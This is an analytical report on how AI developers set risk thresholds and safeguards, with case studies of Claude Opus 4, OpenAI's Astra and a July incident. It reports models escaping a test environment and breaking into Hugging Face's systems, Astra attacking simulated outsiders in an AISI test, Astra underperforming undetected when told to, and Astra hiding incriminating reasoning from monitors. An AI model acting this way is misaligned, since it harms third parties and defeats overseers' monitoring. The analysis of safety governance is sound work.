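- A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards.
- A safeguard standard is what the safeguards must achieve once a model has reached that level.

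The hospital example shows how they fit together. The developer's risk threshold is its limit of one top event (a break-in with the model's help) a year. If attackers make 200 attempts a year, the developer can work out the other two thresholds:

| Attempts an unprotected model could help with | Top events a year without safeguards | Share the safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | none |
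| 20% | 40 | 97.5% |
| 100% | 200 | 99.5% |

The capability threshold is therefore 0.5%, because a weaker model would stay within the limit even without safeguards. The safeguard standard becomes stricter as the model becomes more capable. Both also depend on the number of attackers. With 400 attempts a year, the capability threshold would fall to 0.25%.

Most AI developers publish only the capability threshold in any detail, and they describe it in words. Without a risk threshold, a reader cannot work out how strong the safeguards need to be. A capability threshold alone also does not determine whether a model's risk is acceptable. Good safeguards may keep the risk acceptable even when a model is above the threshold. If far more people misuse a model than the developer expected, it may pose an unacceptable risk despite being below the threshold.

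### How other industries set acceptable risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who live near a hazard. It considers a yearly risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

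The ALARP rule comes from a 1949 court case about a coal miner killed when part of a mine roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose the hospital developer already meets its limit of one top event a year. A weekend monitoring shift would cost $2 million a year and prevent 0.3 top events, each of which costs hospitals $5 million. The shift would save hospitals $1.5 million a year, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. But a cost one-third higher than the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so under ALARP the developer should probably pay for the shift.

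The British regulator also has a guideline that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. Scaling this limit in proportion to deaths gives about 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills 100,000. The expert panel on human-caused epidemics put the yearly risk at 0.3% without further AI progress and 0.4% with advanced AI and a full package of safeguards. The difference of 0.1 percentage points is 10,000 times the scaled limit. This comparison is rough because the panel considered all AI, the guideline covers one site, and the panel's estimates were very uncertain, but it suggests that AI developers might be far from meeting the kind of limit that a chemical plant faces.

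AI developers have good reasons to prefer capability thresholds to limits on estimated risk. They can test a model's abilities before release, whereas a risk estimate also requires them to guess how many people will attempt attacks and how much damage they will do. When the middle half of an expert panel's risk estimates spans a factor of 200, some estimates will fall below almost any numerical limit and others above it. A capability threshold can also give a developer time to prepare safeguards before anyone is harmed. However, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a framework based on capability thresholds doesn't show what they decided.

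### Anthropic's "strong argument"

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. It pairs four capability thresholds with two sets of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to adopt by itself and one that it recommends for the whole industry:

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as its present ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
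| Replacing the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same for well-funded groups |
| Sabotage by AI systems that people rely on and give access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
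| Automating or dramatically speeding up research | Security research, central records, alignment tests and outside review | Strong arguments covering users backed by states, company insiders and the AI itself |

Anthropic does not commit to meeting the recommendations on its own. It expects to meet those for known weapons and for sabotage, but says it cannot guarantee this.

Whether a threshold has been met depends largely on how one interprets "strong" and "significantly". If AI raised the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 0.4%, one reader might call the change significant because the risk grew by a third, while another might dismiss it as only 0.1 percentage points. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment.

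The threshold for automated research is the most numerical of the four, and it shows how hard such definitions are to write. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. For example, if developers normally triple their computing power and make their methods three times as efficient each year, their annual gain is ninefold. At twice the rate of progress, they would make two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

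Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The July revision covers cases where progress would have slowed without AI, but AI keeps it going at the old rate. Even if AI had doubled the speed of research compared with what it would otherwise have been, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because progress is not accelerating. This choice is reasonable if the danger is runaway acceleration, but someone worried about Anthropic's growing dependence on AI to do research might have chosen the opposite. Anthropic made the choice while its models were approaching the threshold.

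Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report every three to six months, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who appoint some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve the report only if a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in the decision. The Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board must approve these changes after consulting the trust.

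### Why Anthropic gave up its earlier commitment

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, made "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic had to have a specified set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Version 2, from October 2024, replaced the fixed tests for each ability with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold, but kept the commitment not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment.

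Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the safeguards that later levels would require. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

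Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research. Anthropic therefore promises to delay development only in certain situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have such arguments, it will at least match their protection. It may also pause at other times.

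These reasons are somewhat persuasive. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it says it rejected that option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. But an if-then commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected keeping it to become hard. The change also shows that a voluntary framework binds a company only as long as its board agrees.

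Anthropic has replaced some firm requirements with public goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) concerns jailbreaks of its protections against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic wanted an internal method of finding them that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and declared the goal complete on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of bounties. The goal was specific enough for outsiders to ask for the comparison, which is harder to do when the requirement is a "strong argument".

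### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the capability.
3. The harm would be severe.
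4. The harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of about 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

The three categories that currently qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. The attacks in the hospital example would qualify only if they could kill thousands of people or do enormous damage.

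Requiring a risk to be measurable keeps the framework practical, but it can exclude dangers because nobody knows how to test for them. OpenAI lists several of these separately as research categories, including deliberate underperformance on tests and attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards. Either could make other test results misleading. For these categories, the framework lists responses such as assuming that the model is more capable than it appears.

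Each tracked category has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and a Critical one creates a new kind of threat. For biological weapons, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without people when connected to laboratory equipment. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

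OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test, and a model that reaches it may have crossed the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, then makes what the framework describes as a holistic judgment from all the evidence. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework requires a measure and a minimum level for each safeguard, but gives no figures for those levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because it does not specify the level of assurance.

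The group only advises OpenAI's leadership, which appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision.

For Critical capabilities, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified them and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing framework. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had announced new security and monitoring requirements and promised that the framework would "evolve". OpenAI therefore wrote the safeguards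 for a Critical model when it already had good reason to think it had one, so an outsider cannot check those safeguards against a standard set beforehand.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework and that most of the document dated from 2023. The version in force was in fact from April 2025, and it had dropped two lower levels, moved nuclear risks to the research list and removed persuasion. In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards from training to release. By early December it did not appear to have published a new version of the framework itself.

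### Google DeepMind's lower tier

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The process starts with the risk before safeguards, which the framework calls inherent risk, and then turns to measures that reduce it. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0, it said that its assessments would include explicit decisions about whether the risk was acceptable, and that it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level.

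Version 3.1 of Google's framework, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. These are lower than the critical levels, so Google can flag a model before it is dangerous enough to need the strictest controls. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses the model against both kinds of level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework also introduced a stronger security standard, Level 2+, which applies to three types of dangerous capability, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026).

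In 2025 OpenAI removed its Low and Medium levels because, it said, they played no part in its decisions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique, argues that the lower levels still helped people think about how dangerous different models were. A scale with more levels also gives earlier warning. If a company reports only that its last four models were "not High", outsiders cannot tell whether the fourth was far below the threshold or just short of it.

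The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier and the stronger security standard. But it calls the added governance section thin and says the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and its code of practice describes one way to comply. Developers who sign the code must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, with at least one tier higher than any the model has reached. They must explain how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also add a safety margin and hold back any model whose risk is not acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability of harm, so each developer chooses its own limit.

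OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. It has none yet for harmful manipulation, although the code requires every signatory to assess that risk. OpenAI says it will not release a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but does not define those levels. It promises to record why it considers a risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. A reviewer could later use the record to check whether any of those conditions had occurred.

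The same document serves as the framework required by SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. That is much less than the thousands of deaths in the *Preparedness Framework*, yet the document's top two tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks match the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical levels almost word for word. OpenAI therefore probably did not derive its capability thresholds from a particular amount of harm.

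The British guideline for industrial disasters also uses a figure of fifty deaths. The regulator combines it with a frequency, once in 5,000 years, whereas California's law refers only to a "foreseeable and material" risk. California's law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds, and then to follow it. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework, so the framework has legal force, but companies also have a reason to keep it vague.

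Developers have responded to regulation by separating their legal compliance documents from their own safety goals. OpenAI has one framework for regulators and another for its own approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic also covers legal definitions in a separate compliance document. This separation may let companies set stricter goals without risking a fine, but regulators may be unable to enforce the most important commitments.

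New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026), it also requires developers to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have gone further by prohibiting the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court decide what was unreasonable. Lawmakers later brought the act closer to California's approach, which relies on publication and reporting.

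### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's absolute risk is all the harm that people might do with it. Its marginal risk is only the harm it adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. A developer can reach opposite decisions depending on which of the two it uses.

Suppose two developers offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and attackers use them for ten hospital break-ins a year that they could not manage without AI. If either developer withdrew its model, the attackers would switch to the other. Each developer's marginal risk is therefore zero, although the two models together make all ten break-ins possible. A limit on marginal risk would restrain neither developer, whereas a limit on absolute risk would restrain both. But if only one developer observed the absolute limit, the hospitals would be no safer. This is why Anthropic argues that the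 strictest safeguards need to apply to the whole industry.

OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's, but this still permits a large reduction. If the competitor's safeguards stop 50% of attacks, OpenAI's could fall from stopping 99% to 51% and still meet this condition. The condition on overall risk would have to prevent such a fall, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

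Comparisons with other companies can also influence a decision without any formal change. OpenAI's advisory group considers, among other evidence, the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

When Anthropic relies on the marginal risk argument, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, in addition to obtaining approval from the board and the trust. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small. These rules make the argument visible but do not limit how much harm it can justify. The policy also does not define when marginal risk plays a "major role", and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy.

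The choice of baseline also matters because small increases compound. If each new model makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the one before, no single release looks like a big change, but after four releases they are about five times as likely to succeed. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic gives the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new chemical and biological weapons. Although these baselines are fixed, both companies can judge the safeguards a capability needs against what their competitors are doing now.

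### The dispute over discretion

One complaint about capability thresholds is that they imply more confidence in the tests than the tests deserve. Suppose the hospital developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. Its tests would detect the ability 80% of the time and never give a false alarm. The tests find nothing. The chance that the model has the ability anyway is:

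(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 17%

If the policy requires safeguards only when tests find the ability, the developer releases the model without them, with a one-in-six chance that the model has the ability. If the policy requires safeguards unless tests rule the ability out, the decision depends on how low that chance must be to count as ruling it out. To bring the chance below 5%, the tests would have to detect the ability about 95% of the time when a model has it.

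OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved towards the more cautious rule. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, and Anthropic adopted its third level of safeguards in May 2025 while unsure whether they were necessary. But neither company specifies how unlikely it must be that a model has crossed a threshold before the company considers this ruled out. Anthropic (2026) conceded in February that confidently ruling out its threshold for AI research had become increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

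Developers defend their discretion mainly by pointing out that fixed tests and rules go out of date. Anthropic's experience with its first policy supports this. The policy required tests every three months, and the company once finished three days late because its staff were improving the tests. It also replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Another rule required a sixfold safety buffer between a model and the next capability threshold, which nobody knew how to establish with confidence. In each case Anthropic broke, or arguably broke, the letter of its policy without obviously making anyone less safe.

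A developer can also use its discretion to weaken a standard just before it applies. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the security requirements for its third safety level, and it put that level into effect the same month. The company explained that misuse of biological knowledge was more likely to come from many users with a working jailbreak than from an employee stealing the model. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has improved its analysis or was not ready to meet its own requirement.

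The developers' argument is stronger for tests than for limits. A test of biological knowledge becomes useless once every new model passes it, so developers need to be able to replace it. But a limit of one top event a year, or a rule that the chance of having missed a dangerous ability must be below 5%, does not go out of date when models improve. Developers could publish limits like these and still choose what evidence to use to show that they meet them.

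If a framework set a numerical limit, a reviewer could challenge a specific figure instead of first having to guess what the developer meant by "sufficiently minimize" or "strong argument". People could still disagree about the figure, since a team that wants to release a model can adjust its estimate to fit the limit, just as an engineer can report 9% instead of 11% to keep a risk out of a red cell on a risk matrix.

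### Common tiers

If all developers used the same tiers, a regulator could compare their models and a company could not gain an advantage by setting its thresholds higher. The present definitions are some way from that. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that takes over AI research, for example:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Replaces all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Works as a superhuman research scientist |
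| Speed | AI progress doubles | A new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Response | More security, monitoring and outside review | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |

If the pace of AI progress tripled, it would probably exceed Anthropic's threshold for speed but not OpenAI's. This comparison is rough because the companies measure progress differently and start from different baselines. A common tier would have to specify the ability, the kind of user, the baseline, the size of the harm and the confidence required.

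The EU's code requires developers to define their own tiers, so "Tier 2" at one company may not match "Tier 2" at another. Anthropic goes further and suggests that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. It also thinks countries should harmonise the standards of evidence. It suggests that auditors or standards organisations could do this by voluntary agreement until governments require it.

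Shared tiers could also spread mistakes. If every company used the same definition and it left out a dangerous ability, no company's framework would cover that ability, whereas if definitions differed, at least one might include it. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting common tiers as a minimum and letting developers add their own.

### Who may accept the risk

Better definitions would not settle who should decide how much risk other people bear. If the hospital developer accepts one break-in a year, it earns income from its customers, while the patients who face cancelled operations gain little or nothing and have no say. In aviation and in British workplaces, a public body sets the limit on behalf of the people at risk. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk, and under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer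 decide whether the benefits to the world justify it.

Companies have a case for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because they know their models best and may have to respond to a new jailbreak within hours. But their knowledge is about how well a safeguard works, and it gives them no special authority on how many cancelled operations are acceptable in exchange for a more useful model. A regulator could set the risk threshold after consulting hospitals and patients, and the developer could choose its tests and safeguards and argue that they meet the threshold.

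That division of work would require a regulator able to judge the argument. Otherwise the developer could meet a strict public limit by making an optimistic private estimate of the number of attackers, and the company would still make the real decision.

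## How developers have judged their own models

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to decide whether a new model was too dangerous for its safeguards. Both have published enough about these decisions to show what evidence they used and where they relied on judgment.

### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had to assess whether the model could give serious help to people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its policy at the time required its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, for any model that had reached this capability threshold or that Anthropic had not shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic had released all its earlier models with second-level safeguards. *Activating ASL-3 protections* says that Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, but applied them anyway.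 It released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time with second-level safeguards.

The new safeguards included classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and a plan to retrain the classifiers on each new kind of jailbreak. They covered only extended help with weapons, and they mainly targeted "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many requests. Anthropic did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. It also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. One limited how fast data could leave the computers that hold the model, so a thief would need a long time to copy it.

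Justifying a precaution like this takes less evidence than concluding that the model is dangerous. Suppose the hospital developer can add a safeguard that costs $10 million a year in computing, staff and blocked legitimate work. The safeguard would prevent $200 million of harm a year if the new model has a dangerous ability, and none otherwise. It is worth its cost if the chance that the model has the ability is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. Two experts who put that chance at 20% and 70% should therefore both want the safeguard.

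Even with this precaution, Anthropic still had to make two difficult judgments: whether it could rule out that Opus 4 needed protections beyond the third level, which is the same kind of question one level higher, and whether the new safeguards worked well enough. The announcement reports tests suggesting that the classifiers could substantially reduce the success of jailbreaks, but doesn't estimate the remaining risk.

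Anthropic kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. The safeguards instead became a minimum, and in July 2026 the company's policy still committed it to protections at least as strong as those it had then. Anthropic was able to be cautious partly because the safeguards were ready. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it had started work on them before it had a model that might need them.

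### Asking the staff

Precaution is much harder when the safeguards do not exist yet. Anthropic doubted that a single company could provide the protections its later safety levels would have required, so it had more reason to show that a model was below the next thresholds. In February 2026, it tried to show this for automated research with the survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, but METR pointed out in its review that the company had followed up only with the five who gave worrying answers.

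As a piece of expert elicitation, the survey had one real strength. People who use a model for research every day have better evidence about its research ability than almost anyone outside the company. But they work with the same model on similar tasks and hear one another's opinions, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If *n* experts' errors have an average correlation of *ρ* (rho), their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent experts:

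Equivalent number of independent experts = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the judgments of 16 employees have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to about 2.9 independent judgments. Asking another 16 colleagues would raise that number only to 3.1. A few researchers from universities or other companies, given access to the model, would probably raise it more.

The follow-up questions also pushed the result toward making the model look safer. In a hypothetical case, four of the 16 employees really think the chance is at least 50%, but one of those four and three of the other 12 misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six answers then look worrying. If the company checks only those six, it corrects the three that were too high but misses the one that was too low, leaving three worrying answers instead of the true four. That is closer than six, but the remaining error is always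 in the direction of safety. Checking all 16 answers would have removed it.

Even a unanimous answer of "less than 50%" would not have been enough to rule out the ability, because the developer in the $10 million safeguard calculation should act at 5%.

A better survey would ask each employee for a lowest, a highest and a best probability. It would also replace "entry-level researcher" with something a manager could observe, such as how many of the 20 tasks given to new researchers last month the model would complete to an acceptable standard. The three-month horizon is useful because Anthropic could later score the answers, whereas panels that estimate the risk of an epidemic cannot score theirs. If the model had not replaced anyone after three months, an employee who had said 10% would have a Brier score of 0.01, and one who had said 45% would have a score of 0.20. One question is weak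 evidence of who forecasts well, but a company that repeated the survey for every model would gradually learn whose estimates to trust.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The company had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert assessments. A model is Critical in this area if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

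OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began to monitor all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay. The article said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development in response to safety concerns.

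It is harder to say how much the threshold itself slowed OpenAI down. The two-week training pause that received the most attention followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI later wrote that it had used the pause to make its training infrastructure more secure. The finding about Astra added requirements, such as monitoring whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, then restarted it on 28 August, four days before announcing its verdict on Astra.

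That verdict, on 1 September, was that Astra met the Critical threshold. It used three kinds of evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI did not rely on this alone.
- On a new internal benchmark of 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
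- In tests led by experts, Astra found new flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined them into working attacks.

The definition refers to "many" critical systems, but these published examples cover only a few. Experts therefore had to judge how far the results would extend to other systems. OpenAI did not need to be certain, because overestimating this would have led to unnecessary safeguards.

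The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI's verdicts on Astra's other abilities also depended on judgment. OpenAI treated the model as High for biological and chemical weapons because it passed three of four indicative thresholds. One of these was a score of 80% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra scored 63%, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, since a jailbreak might remove them, which raised the score to 90%. The difference is equivalent to about 16 refused questions. Without them, Astra answered about 38 of 44 correctly, or 86%, so it would still have passed. Counting refusals as failures would have put Astra below the threshold and made a model trained to refuse look less capable than it was.

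OpenAI judged that Astra was below the High level for AI self-improvement. If that judgment were wrong, a dangerous ability would lack the required safeguards, so the judgment needed stronger evidence. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, could do so without its monitors detecting it. Nothing suggests that Astra did this in the self-improvement tests, but OpenAI could not rely on its monitors to detect it.

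According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders decide such questions on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews a Safeguards Report before each release decision. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that in July OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

### Why OpenAI considered the safeguards adequate

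OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It argued that safeguards had to cover two paths to severe harm, and that on both of them they "sufficiently minimize" the risk:

| Path to harm | Main safeguards | Evidence from tests |
|---|---|---|
| People use Astra for cyberattacks | Trained refusal, classifiers, checks across conversations, limited access to the strongest cyber abilities | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
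| Astra takes harmful actions that nobody asked for | Training to respect restrictions, monitoring that can stop a task | In hard cyber tests, Astra never attacked planted targets outside its task, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so about 55% of the time |

The 91.5% applies to the model without its classifiers, so it measures only one barrier. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past them, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting access may give more protection. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) described a plan to give the advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to people doing defensive security work. This keeps the abilities away from most attackers and does not depend on recognising a harmful request.

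Much of the evidence on unwanted actions compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation, OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 real tasks from its own engineers, and a monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. If Astra attempted something harmful half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but each attempt was three times as likely to succeed, the harm would rise by half.

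The comparison may also make Astra look better than it is. The program looked for misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so part of the fall in flags could be due to misbehaviour that the program missed. The same weakness would affect OpenAI's monitoring of customers' use of Astra. A bow-tie analyst would record it as a common cause that affects both one barrier and the evidence for another. OpenAI replies that Astra evaded monitors mainly when testers pushed it to. The company regards training the model to behave well as the main safeguard and monitoring as an extra layer. Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning caught much more than those with access only to its reasoning.

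Results from a UK AI Security Institute test, which OpenAI published in the system card, were less reassuring. The institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where the internet seemed to be available by accident. Astra attacked simulated outsiders in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's own test with planted targets had found no attacks, which shows how much results can depend on who designs the test. The institute's results also suggest that stating the limits clearly is a simple safeguard for anyone running such challenges.

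OpenAI amended the system card six days after the release to add that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra would be reliable in other settings. The caveat was fair, but neither announcement gave a figure for the remaining risk, so a reader could check most of the evidence and still not know how much risk OpenAI had decided to accept.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July incident arose from a less visible decision about how much protection an internal test needed. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, mainly a research model it never intended to release. The models involved, which did not include Astra, got out of their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

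OpenAI had a good reason to switch some safeguards off. A model that refuses to attack anything will score badly on a test of attacking, and the developer will underestimate what it could do after a jailbreak. OpenAI (2026), in its first account of the incident, said that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off for this purpose. That argument does not apply to every safeguard, however:

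| Safeguard | Would it distort the measurement? | During the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | Yes | Reduced or off |
| Isolation from the internet | No | On, but the models got around it |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Very little | Not running |

OpenAI already had such monitoring but did not run it on these tests. It says it had concentrated on its internal coding agents and main training runs, which it considered the riskiest because they combine strong abilities with access to tools and networks. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

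This was an error in matching the safeguards to the hazard. Refusals and classifiers mainly guard against customers who ask for something harmful. In the tests, the hazard was a model with strong hacking skills, fewer refusals and a goal that it might not be able to reach honestly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 test tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed with one another during the incident. With refusals reduced and no monitoring, safety depended almost entirely on isolation, and the test rewarded models for breaking barriers of that kind.

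OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team saw models reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that the tests continued. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation into a related fault, but the people leading it did not know the significance of what the first team had seen. They fixed the fault, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own models.

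As with the Space Shuttle, some people in the organisation had better evidence than those who decided whether to go ahead. An expert panel would have helped only if someone had asked the team that saw the problem in May.

OpenAI has since claimed that the safeguards it had on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. It bases this on later tests, in which the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face.

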